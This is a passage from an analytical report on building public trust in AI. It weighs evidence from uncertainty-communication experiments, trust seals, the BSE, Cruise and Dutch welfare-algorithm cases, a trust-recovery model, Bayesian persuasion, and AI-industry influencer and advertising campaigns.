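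Across the experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. It made almost no difference to trust in the people responsible for the number. The researchers then tested ranges in an article about unemployment on the BBC News website, and the 1,531 readers who rated it showed no loss of trust in the number or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, from a survey experiment with 10,519 people.

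In one less encouraging online experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues made the range half as wide for some people and twice as wide for others, but this did not change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers noticed the uncertainty but not its size, perhaps because they lacked the context to judge whether a range was wide. If people respond to AI in the same way, they might react no differently to an app said to read 94% to 98% of labels correctly than to one said to read 80% to 100%, although the second could be far more dangerous. Showing people both apps' figures together, or the accuracy of a human translator, might help.

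These results carry over to AI only in part. The vaccine studies concerned a product that worked, so most people who turned it down because of its drawbacks were making a mistake. When an AI system is unproven, some people who turn it down will be right to do so, and lower acceptance is less of a loss. National statisticians can calculate a range with well-understood methods, whereas the developer of a chatbot may have no good estimate of how often it is wrong. The BBC's readers also rated the statisticians highly already, but AI companies lack that reputation.

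Candour can also be strategic. A company might admit that its chatbot sometimes makes spelling mistakes so that people believe it when it says the chatbot is safe. In the vaccine experiments, people couldn't check whether the message had left out something worse. Openness therefore earns warranted trust only if somebody can discover and punish such omissions.

### Trust seals

Certification seals are supposed to spare people from having to judge a company themselves. In a study first presented in 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed the privacy seal of TRUSTe, a certification company, with websites that didn't. Those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, according to a separate service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

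Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A dishonest site gains much more from a seal than a famous, honest shop that customers already trust, so it is more eager to apply. If the certifier hardly checks applicants, the dishonest site gets the seal.

Suppose there are 1,000 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones. One in ten honest sites and three in ten dishonest ones apply for a seal, and the certifier accepts them all. Of the 130 sites with a seal, 30 (23%) are dishonest, compared with 7% of the sites without one. A customer who chooses a site with a seal is therefore more than three times as likely to get a dishonest one as a customer who chooses a site without a seal.

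The result reverses if the certifier rejects nine out of ten dishonest applicants and accepts all the honest ones. Then 3 of 103 sealed sites are dishonest, or about 3%, compared with nearly 10% of sites without the seal. Edelman's evidence fits this, because the Better Business Bureau checked applicants for its rival seal more carefully, and that seal did not have the same problem.

Edelman studied which websites had seals in the 2000s. He did not study how customers reacted to the seals, and he did not study AI systems. But the same incentives would apply to the voluntary AI certificates that the Digital Trust Council proposes. A little-known developer with a weak product has more to gain from a certificate than a famous one with a good product. Before a government encourages people to look for a certificate, it could test a random sample of AI systems with and without one, much as Edelman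 did with websites, and see which group fails more often.

### Whose trust carries over to AI

A government might try to raise trust in AI by strengthening trust in the institutions around it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) examined whether people who trust institutions also view AI favourably, using provisional data from the World Values Survey. The survey asked 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who gave a view, 57% said it is good.

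The best predictor was a belief that science and technology make the world better, which ranked among the leading predictors in every country. Trust in institutions was a much less consistent predictor. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, leaving out their opinions of AI. Confidence in institutions was associated with a favourable view of AI in only some of these groups. The association with trust in the media and experts could weaken or reverse once the researchers accounted for related attitudes.

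Distrust of institutions can also make AI more attractive. Flanders and Nungsari describe two possible reasons for a favourable view of AI. Some people may trust their government to control it, while others may think their officials are corrupt and hope that a machine will be fairer. They cite an experiment by Molina and Sundar on online content moderation, in which people who distrusted humans could trust AI more. The World Values Survey can't show how common either reason is, because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace an institution.

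This seems to conflict with the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which confidence in institutions and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. But they asked about the organisations that develop and use AI, which is much closer to asking about AI itself. Flanders and Nungsari asked about confidence in institutions generally, and about whether AI is good for humanity. Someone could answer "yes" to the second question without trusting any existing system. Both surveys show correlations, so neither shows that a better-run government would make people trust AI more.

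Even if general trust carries over, it applies to bad systems as well as good ones. Trust in a particular regulator is more useful, provided the regulator takes bad apps off the market.

Of the methods below, only matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence measurably improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but that result came from a simulation.

| Method | Effect on trust | Effect on telling good systems from bad |
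|---|---|---|
| Longer explanations | Raise it | None found |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Raises or lowers it, depending on the answer | Improves it, though people's own answers got no better |
| Education | Unclear; correlations point both ways | Untested; more knowledgeable people distinguish more between tasks |
| Seeing a system make mistakes | Lowers it, sometimes too much | Gives real evidence, but people may reject good systems |
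| Positive examples | Raised it in one poll with no reported comparison group | Untested; the rise applied to AI in general |
| Admitting AI use | Lowers trust in the person, or in news with a detailed notice | Uncertain; news readers checked sources more |
| Candour about drawbacks | Raised trust in health authorities but lowered acceptance of vaccines | Depends on whether someone can expose omissions |
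| Giving a range for a figure | Lowers it very slightly | Weak; people barely noticed how wide the range was |
| Trust seals | Not measured by Edelman | Harmful with lax checks, helpful with strict ones |
| General trust in institutions | Varies between groups of people | Untested; helpful only if the institutions catch bad systems |

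## What happened when confidence ran ahead of safety or behind it

Past cases provide most of the evidence on what happens when a reassuring message proves wrong years later. In some, officials or companies promoted confidence in something less safe than they said, while in others the public rejected a technology probably safer than people feared.

### British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986, and it spread through cattle feed made partly from the remains of other animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef.

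Some civil servants were worried early on. Nick Brown, the agriculture minister, told Parliament that ministers had known of these concerns since 24 February 1988 and had not told the public (Hansard, 2001). Brown was criticising a rival party's government, but he was summarising an independent inquiry's findings.

In 1989, a scientific working party thought it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

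On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans as variant CJD, a fatal brain disease. By October 2000 the disease had killed 80 people in Britain, and the total later reached 178.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the BSE inquiry. Brown read its main conclusions to the House of Commons in a statement printed in Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000). The inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to humans was remote. It had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But Phillips concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that the public felt betrayed when they learned the truth.

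The reassurance probably also made beef less safe. In 1989, the government banned the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. Phillips found that it had not explained the possible human risk to those who had to carry out and enforce such precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is safe has little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord. Earlier calculations in this debate treat a system's reliability as fixed while people decide how far to trust it, but here the reassurance may have led people to take less care in making beef safe.

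Phillips thought nobody should criticise individuals for following the policy of reassurance, since its faults were clear only in hindsight. This is fair to officials who believed the risk was remote, but it is less convincing as a defence of what they left out, because the working party had written its warning in 1989 and they could have repeated it then.

If people had reacted as they did in the vaccine experiments, repeating it would have led more of them to stop eating beef, and farmers would have lost money years earlier, but trust in the authorities would have been higher.

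The next government announced a fund to care for patients and promised financial help for their families. It also set up an independent Food Standards Agency, put consumer representatives on scientific advisory committees and began to publish the advice that ministers received. These reforms make it harder for a ministry to withhold doubts about food safety, without assuring people that food is safe.

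### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In January 2023, Guzman reported in *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* that cars from Cruise and its rival Waymo were breaking road rules and disrupting traffic.

That summer Cruise tried to improve the public's view of its cars. On 30 June it announced a road safety partnership with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a respected American charity. In its press release, the charity described a "shared goal of safer roadways" (MADD, 2023). About two weeks later, Cruise ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and several local papers under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". According to *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (Dnistran, 2023), the company pointed out that more than 40,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before. A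 former head of the federal road safety regulator criticised the advertisement.

The figure for deaths was accurate, but Cruise had no evidence that its own cars would kill fewer people. By October 2023, its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At the average American rate at the time, human drivers would be involved in 0.06 to 0.07 deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths meant almost nothing. Cruise had better evidence about collisions.

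In August, California allowed driverless taxis to operate across more of San Francisco. Headlines on Fortune's *Cruise LLC* page describe residents protesting with traffic cones and, a week later, a Cruise car colliding with a fire engine.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. She landed in the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. ETA's *Humans make terrible drivers* says the car dragged her 20 feet. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit and accused executives of trying to conceal what had happened. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, left within weeks.

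The dispute was mainly about a video. The department said Cruise had shown it footage that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a bad internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

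Hours before the department announced the suspension, Mary Barra, the head of General Motors, told analysts that Cruise's cars were involved in "far fewer collisions than human drivers" (Hull and Welch, 2023). That may have been true, but Cruise lost its permit because regulators could no longer believe what it told them, and better collision figures from Cruise could not restore their trust. The advertisement had encouraged the public to judge Cruise by a very high standard, though it didn't cause the crash or the false report.

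Cruise's competitors suffered too. ETA describes defenders of self-driving cars hurrying to distinguish Cruise from more careful companies as doubts spread about the whole industry. Waymo kept its permit and now has a far stronger safety record. People who lost confidence in all driverless cars after October 2023 wrongly judged Waymo by Cruise's failure. A campaign to raise trust in "AI" similarly treats different companies as if they were the same.

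### Two Dutch welfare scandals

The Dutch government has used algorithms to look for welfare fraud in at least two controversial programmes, which commentators often confuse. Around 26,000 people were wrongfully accused in the childcare benefits affair, which involved the tax authority. The Tony Blair Institute mistakenly attributes that figure to SyRI, a separate fraud-detection system.

SyRI combined records that different public bodies held about the same person, covering 17 kinds of data including work, tax, housing and benefits. It gave points for signs of possible fraud, such as a bank balance that grew very quickly or several vehicles registered in a short time. If someone's score passed a threshold, an official reviewed the case and could pass on a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating.

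In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to compare records. But they struck down the law behind SyRI, the government's fraud-detection system, because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The state would not reveal the risk model, even to the court, saying that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said inspectors had validated the model but gave the judges no evidence of this to examine. The government didn't have to tell people that it had used their data or filed a risk report about them.

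The Hague District Court agreed with the groups suing over SyRI that the system might produce biased results, and said it could not tell whether the safeguards were good enough. It did not find that SyRI had accused thousands of innocent people. The government had started only five SyRI projects since 2015, all in what it considered problem districts. The groups argued that this would confirm prejudices about those districts, because inspectors find more fraud where they look for it. If 20 people in each of two districts are cheating, and inspectors search only one district and catch 15, the records will show 15 cheats there and none in the other, although both have 20.

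The state's worry about people gaming the system was reasonable, but it didn't require complete secrecy. An independent expert could have examined the risk model in confidence and published a conclusion. The judges noted that the law didn't require such a review before a project began.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud. It often demanded that they repay their whole allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose whom to check, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A parliamentary committee called its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021.

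The algorithm was only part of the problem, because officials also applied an all-or-nothing rule on repayment, which judges upheld for years. A more accurate risk score would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but any still flagged for a small mistake could have lost just as much.

In both cases, government officials trusted their own systems and rules too much, and claimants could do little about it. Neither case involved a campaign to win public trust. A readable case file and a working appeal might have protected a parent who was wrongly told she owed €40,000, but better publicity would not have.

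### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

People who want to build trust early usually point to technologies that the public rejected. The Tony Blair Institute's examples are nuclear power in Germany and genetically modified (GM) crops. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the German government decided to close all the country's reactors by 2022. The Institute says this increased fossil fuel use, raised electricity prices and slowed progress on climate change.

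The losses appear to be large. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that closing nuclear plants cost German society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this was the cost of deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delays to Golden Rice, a GM crop that contains a source of vitamin A, had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade.

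Neither figure measures only the losses from distrust. In 2002, Germany passed its first law to phase out nuclear power. Its government gave the reactors extra years in 2010 and withdrew that extension after Fukushima, so much of the loss came from a policy that predated the accident. The estimate for Golden Rice assumes that the crop was ready for farmers, but breeders were still having trouble producing varieties that yielded well, which a regulator's approval would not have solved. The losses from distrust could be far smaller than these estimates and still be serious.

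Overconfident officials may also have caused some of the distrust. For decades, Japanese utilities and ministries assured people that a severe nuclear accident would not happen. In 2002, Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, admitted falsifying safety records. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand, but the company did not build new defences in time. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

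TEPCO admitted in October 2012 that it had avoided stronger precautions partly because it feared they would make the public think its nuclear plants were unsafe. Companies that promise an accident is impossible find it awkward to hold evacuation drills. As with British beef, an effort to keep people calm increased the danger.

This history gave the Japanese public good reason to distrust TEPCO and its regulators. It was weaker evidence about German reactors, which face no large tsunamis and had different owners and inspectors. Germans who became more worried about their own regulators' honesty were justified only if those regulators worked in a similar way.

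The British public first accepted GM food and then rejected it. In 1996, two British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. Later that year, American exporters began shipping GM and ordinary soya beans mixed together. Shoppers could no longer tell which foods contained GM ingredients, and they had recently learned that official assurances about beef were wrong. By 1999, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products.

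Large scientific reviews have since found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones, so much of the public's fear of eating them was misplaced. But people had accepted the purée when they could choose it and had something to gain from it. It's hard to say how much the loss of choice mattered compared with BSE, campaigns by environmental groups and a scientist's widely reported claim in 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats. If BSE was an important cause, the reassurance about beef also damaged confidence in GM food, an unrelated product.

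### What the cases have in common

In the cases where confidence was too high, someone inside the organisation usually had a reason for doubt that the public didn't hear. British civil servants raised the possibility of human infection, TEPCO's engineers calculated the height of the tsunami, and Cruise's staff had seen the video. SyRI is harder to classify, because its critics never saw enough of the system to learn what its operators knew.

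The British government believed what it said about beef, whereas Cruise admitted to filing a false report. The government's sincerity did not protect people from variant CJD or stop the public from feeling betrayed. Similarly, a minister who promotes a chatbot may sincerely believe it is reliable and still pass on only the favourable part of what the experts said.

The cases differ in whether people could opt out. Shoppers could stop buying beef, and many did in March 1996, which put immediate pressure on farmers and the government. Passengers could avoid Cruise's taxis, but that choice didn't protect the pedestrian who was dragged by one. Dutch parents could not choose another tax authority. Where people could not opt out, change came from a regulator, a court or a parliament, and in the Netherlands it took years. Even among those who could opt out, many beef eaters learned of the risk too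 late to avoid it.

The overconfident cases give a government reason to check, before it reassures people, whether it is leaving out any doubts its own experts have and whether the people responsible for safety will take the reassurance as permission to relax. They don't show that governments should never reassure people.

### Why a few cases can mislead

Historians know about these cases because they ended badly. When a government reassures people and nothing goes wrong, there is no judicial inquiry lasting nearly three years to document what happened.

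Suppose officials reassure the public about 100 new products before the evidence is complete. Ninety turn out to be safe, and each of the other ten leads to an inquiry. Someone who reads only the inquiries will find that reassurance failed every time, although it failed one time in ten. The inquiries also contain little about what people gained from the 90 safe products, which matters for judging whether one failure in ten is acceptable.

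The same problem affects the cases of misplaced distrust. Advocates of early trust remember GM crops and nuclear power because people rejected them. They have less reason to mention microwave ovens, which some people feared at first but bought anyway. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) says that a technology's safety and the public's confidence in it have historically been "rarely well aligned". That may be right, but histories rarely cover products that people trusted about the right amount, so the two would seem poorly aligned even if they usually matched.

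Researchers who wanted to find out how often early reassurance fails would have to list products before knowing how they turned out, record what officials said about each, and follow them all. They would also need to include cases where officials admitted doubts, because candour may sometimes have scared people away from useful products.

Individual cases are better evidence about how a failure happens. Phillips's team could read memos from the time and see who knew what and when. Its finding that officials failed to tell the people enforcing the rules about the possible risk therefore doesn't depend on how many other reassurances succeeded. Comparing similar organisations can also help. Cruise and Waymo ran driverless taxis in the same city, under the same regulators, and only Cruise lost its permit. But Waymo had no comparable crash to report, so the comparison doesn't prove that Waymo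 would have been more honest about one.

### A model of how trust recovers

In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) use a mathematical model to examine when public trust in governments' use of AI would recover after a scandal. They simulated the model with invented numbers and have not fitted it to any real scandal.

The model has two main variables, which change at each step in time. *T* is a person's trust in the AI systems that public institutions use, on a scale from 0 to 2. *S* is how much controversy about those systems the person perceives. For one person, the rule for trust is roughly

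next *T* = *a* × (average trust of the people they listen to) + (1 − *a*) × (their original trust) − *b* × *S*.

People are partly influenced by others, partly stick to their first opinion, and lose trust when there is controversy. The number *a* measures how easily others influence them, and *b* measures how strongly they react to controversy.

Controversy consists of a constant background level, *μ*, plus a memory of the past, *H*:

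*S* = *μ* + *H*

next *H* = *γH* + *βS* + *αT*.

*γ* is how much of the old controversy people still remember at the next step, and *β* is how much existing controversy creates more, for instance when journalists respond to one revelation by looking for others. The last term makes failures attract more attention when people trust the systems more. Lai and colleagues present this as a modelling choice, not something they have observed.

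They also assume that people always listen to the same others, that the background level of controversy stays constant, and that the other numbers stay the same during a scandal. They treat every effect as proportional to its cause, so a scandal twice as large does twice the damage.

If trust has only a weak effect on controversy, as in most of the simulations, whether trust recovers after a scandal depends almost entirely on *γ* + *β*. The scandal's effects fade if this sum is below about 1 and grow if it is above. In simulations with five people and *γ* = 0.5, the effects began to grow at *β* ≈ 0.50. With *β* = 0.3, they began to grow at *γ* ≈ 0.70.

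The sum *γ* + *β* also determines how long recovery takes. At 0.9, about 90% of any extra controversy remains after each step, so it takes nearly seven steps to halve. At 0.99, halving takes about 69 steps. The model has no fixed unit of time, so a step could be a day or a month.

In another simulation, Lai and colleagues added a burst of controversy to three groups of ten people. In the first group, people listened to a random mix of others. The second was split into two camps that hardly listened to each other, and in the third, most people listened mainly to one central person. All three groups recovered, and they would have stopped recovering at nearly the same values of *γ* and *β*, but the two camps settled at different levels of trust.

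In Lai and colleagues' model, people's original level of trust has no effect on whether trust recovers. They conclude that a highly trusted system can be fragile and a distrusted one stable. For a government planning a campaign, this would mean raising trust in advance does not help that trust survive a scandal. But the model assumes that all effects are proportional, which rules out any influence of the starting level on recovery. Real people may give an institution they trust the benefit of the doubt, or feel more betrayed by it, and the model can't be used to tell which.

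The model also has no variable for how an institution responds, so drawing lessons about institutions requires further guesswork. A regulator that investigates quickly and publishes everything it finds might lower *β*, because journalists would have less left to uncover. Compensating victims might lower *γ* by giving people less reason to keep returning to the subject. If so, opening Britain's food safety committees to outsiders could have helped trust recover from a later scare, whereas an advertising campaign that only raised people's original trust would not have. Preventing some failures would lower the background level, *μ*, which in the model raises average trust but does not affect whether trust recovers from a shock.

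To test these guesses, researchers could track trust month by month after many scandals and see whether it returned faster where an independent body had investigated. They would need to measure redress separately, because Lai and colleagues warn that controversy can also die down when people with a real grievance give up. If Dutch newspapers had lost interest in the childcare benefits affair after the first few complaints, the model would have counted that as a recovery even though the parents still owed the money.

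## What separates building trust from persuading

Marketing can be good for the people it persuades. When a health service urges people to take a vaccine that has passed its trials, it is trying to persuade them, and most of them are better off for it. In complaining that trustworthy AI is a marketing story, Metzinger assumes that marketing is bad, but a campaign to raise trust in AI is objectionable only if something is wrong with how it persuades people or with what it persuades them to believe.

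### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a hospital has software that spots 94% of fractures on X-rays, while its doctors spot 90%. The hospital informs patients if it gives them both figures and leaves the choice to them. If it also argues that they should choose the software because it misses fewer fractures, it is using rational persuasion. If it tells hesitant patients that everyone else in the waiting room has agreed, it is probably manipulating them, even if they have all agreed.

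Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three main accounts, one of which is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, applies this account to the internet and treats online manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), cites journalists' reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless".

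On another account, manipulation is trickery, which means getting someone to hold a false belief, feel an unsuitable emotion or pay attention to the wrong thing. Others treat it as pressure that falls short of force, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Each account leaves out some cases. A teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, but many people would call nagging manipulative.

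The trickery account is the most useful for judging trust campaigns, because a campaigner can create a false belief using only true statements. It also helps in judging emotional appeals. Noggle points out that graphic smoking warnings are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. Smoking kills, so fear is an appropriate response. By the same standard, an advertisement that calms people about an AI system is fair if the system is safe, and a trick if the advertiser knows that it isn't. If nobody knows yet whether the system is safe, people have no good reason to feel calm.

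Campaigners sometimes reply that every message steers people somehow. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and patients are more likely to accept it when they hear the survival rate. Noggle answers that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a minister has to begin a speech about AI somewhere, but is still responsible if they choose an opening because it will stop people from asking about errors.

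### What can be wrong with a trust campaign

Four features give people grounds to object to a trust campaign.

Hidden sponsorship prevents people from taking the speaker's interests into account. If a mother recommends a homework app in a video, her followers will probably take it as one parent's honest opinion. They would be more cautious if they knew the developer had paid her. Her recommendation could still be right, but the payment means she might have made it even if the app were bad.

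Selective evidence can mislead people even when each statement is accurate. Suppose a company tests its translation app in ten languages, and the app reads 99% of labels correctly in three of them and 80% in the other seven. An advertisement that gives only the 99% figure, and names the three languages in small print, could mislead buyers without lying. All communicators leave things out, but they do wrong when they omit something that would have changed the listener's decision, as British ministers did when they repeated the scientists' reassurance about beef without the warning.

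Some campaigns also appeal to something other than reliability, such as patriotism or the fear of being left behind. Trust that comes from patriotism is not warranted, because it would stay the same if the system got worse. Such an appeal is a fault only when the audience is deciding whether to rely on a system. Someone deciding whether to invest in an AI company can reasonably care about things besides reliability.

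The last feature of persuasion is that its aim is fixed before the evidence is in. Health officials promote a vaccine because it did well in trials, and would have dropped it if it had done badly. If a government would promote an AI system whatever the trials found, the promotion is no evidence that the system works. Citizens may not realise this, since they usually assume officials have looked into a product before recommending it.

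The philosopher Alan Strudler, whom Noggle quotes, says an influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. This suggests a publicity test, which a campaign passes if it would still work after the organisers announced its purpose and who was paying for it. The vaccine campaign passes easily, but the mother's video may well fail.

The publicity test can go wrong in both directions. Open pressure passes it, since nagging works even on people who know what the nagger wants. An honest campaign can fail it if people dislike the sponsor. If a tobacco company paid for a sound study of a cancer-screening tool, many readers would stop believing the study once they knew who had funded it. The company should then let someone readers trust check its data, rather than hide its name.

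### How an honest test can steer people

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that someone can steer a perfectly rational audience without lying or hiding anything. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result truthfully to a judge. The example also applies to an AI developer who chooses how to test a system.

Suppose that 30 out of every 100 new AI systems are reliable, and nobody can tell which. The public gains 1 from adopting a reliable system, loses 1 from adopting an unreliable one, and gets 0 from refusing. By the earlier threshold formula, the public should adopt a system if its chance of being reliable is at least 0.5. Without a test, that chance is 0.3, so the public refuses every system. The developer wants the public to adopt as many systems as possible.

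With a perfect test, 30 systems pass and the public adopts those 30. But the developer can do better with a lenient test that passes every reliable system and a fraction *q* of the unreliable ones. When a system passes, the chance that it is reliable is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least 0.5 when *q* is at most 3/7. So the developer sets *q* to 3/7, and 30 of the 70 unreliable systems pass along with the 30 reliable ones.

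| Test | Systems adopted, out of 100 | Unreliable systems adopted | Public's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Lenient (*q* = 3/7) | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The lenient test doubles adoption, but half of the adopted systems are unreliable. The public is no better off than with no test, because the harm from the bad systems cancels the benefit from the good ones. The developer still passes the publicity test, because people who know exactly how lenient the test is and what the developer wants are right to adopt a system that passes, since it has an even chance of being reliable.

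When failures do more harm, people adopt fewer unreliable systems, but the public is no better off overall. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the developer can pass only one unreliable system in 21. People then adopt about 33 systems, and the harm from the roughly three unreliable ones still cancels the benefit from the other 30.

The result depends on several assumptions. The developer and the public agree that a system has a 0.3 chance of being reliable, and the developer doesn't know in advance which systems are. The public knows how the test works and has no other evidence. The developer has to report the test result honestly. People adopt a system when the odds that it is reliable are exactly even. If they required slightly better odds, the developer would make the test slightly stricter and the public would gain slightly.

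Kamenica and Gentzkow think these conditions roughly fit drug trials, in which companies have to register the design before the trial starts. AI companies often choose their own tests, but the public seldom knows how many bad systems would pass them. If people wrongly believed that a test was perfect, the developer could pass all 100 systems, and the public would lose 40 overall.

A campaign to raise trust before the test can also do damage. Suppose it persuades people that 40 systems in 100 are reliable, when the true number is 30. The developer can now pass two-thirds of the unreliable systems, and people will still think a system that passes has an even chance of being reliable. They adopt about 77 systems, of which 47 are unreliable, and lose about 17 overall, which leaves them worse off than if there had been no campaign and no test.

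An extra check by an independent laboratory may not solve the problem. Suppose the laboratory passes every reliable system and catches half of the unreliable ones that the developer has passed. If the developer's test stayed the same, the public would gain 15. But a developer who expected the extra check could loosen its own test to pass 60 of the 70 unreliable systems. The laboratory would catch 30 of them, the other 30 would reach the public, and the gain would again be zero. It would be better for an independent body to choose the test and the pass mark from the start.

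All of this happens because the developer profits from adoption whether or not the system works. A developer that had to pay for the harm its systems caused would have a reason to choose a stricter test.

### Paid influencers and election advertisements

Build American AI is a nonprofit group that promotes the AI industry's views. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Unlike the super PAC, the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. According to Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists*, the super PAC's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each.

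In spring 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises the report. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars per video to warn that Chinese progress in AI threatened Americans' jobs, privacy and security. The agencies suggested scripts that influencers could use while cooking or looking after children. Some influencers refused because they didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

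The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, called the posts "undisclosed influencer ads" in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad*. That description is a little too strong. IBTimes UK reports that influencers labelled some of the posts as advertisements but did not always make clear who was paying. Viewers of those posts could tell that somebody had paid, but not always that it was a group with ties to AI executives. The headline also names OpenAI as a funder, but the money that Tech Brew lists came from Brockman and his wife.

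When Build American AI launched in October 2025, the heads of Leading the Future told Axios that they would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge misinformation from "ideological groups". These are legitimate aims, and competition with China is a legitimate policy issue. But that competition has no bearing on whether a chatbot gives a parent good advice, and a mother praising AI in her kitchen while warning about China can easily lead people to confuse the two issues.

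The campaign probably fails the publicity test. The organisers could have run the same message under their own name, and presumably paid lifestyle influencers instead because followers see them as independent. Researchers could check by showing half of a group the original video and the other half a version that opens with the sponsor's name and aims. If both halves were equally persuaded, hiding the funding would have made little difference.

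This may not have been an isolated case. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, alleges that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts named no sponsor, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Model Republic inferred most of the payments, and it has ties to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies.

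Some election advertisements avoid the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the American midterm elections. One advertisement told voters in Utah that they could trust a Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". AI-funded groups supported both candidates. The two messages conflict, so the sponsors presumably cared about something else, such as how the candidates would vote on AI. A voter who knew this might still have chosen the same candidate, but would have had a better idea of what the sponsors wanted in return.

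### Advertisements for data centres

Build American AI's campaign for data centres is more open, because the group announced it under its own name, although its donors can stay anonymous. Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, reports that the group had about $50 million and would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It planned to spend the money on activities including advertising, research and "public education".

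Advertisements for a proposed data centre can fairly appeal to something other than the reliability of AI. People who live nearby want to know about jobs, taxes, water and electricity bills, and a reliable chatbot wouldn't make up for a higher bill. The advertisements should therefore give a balanced account of the local benefits and drawbacks. Tech Brew reports that Meta spent $6 million on television advertisements about the jobs that data centres create. A resident would also need to know how many of those jobs last after construction ends, and what the town gives up in return.

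*The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), a critical newsletter article, quotes a post in which Build American AI said that data centres "power the very technology that makes reading posts like this possible". Social media does run on data centres, but it worked before the current building boom, so a town could refuse a new AI data centre without anyone losing the ability to read the post.

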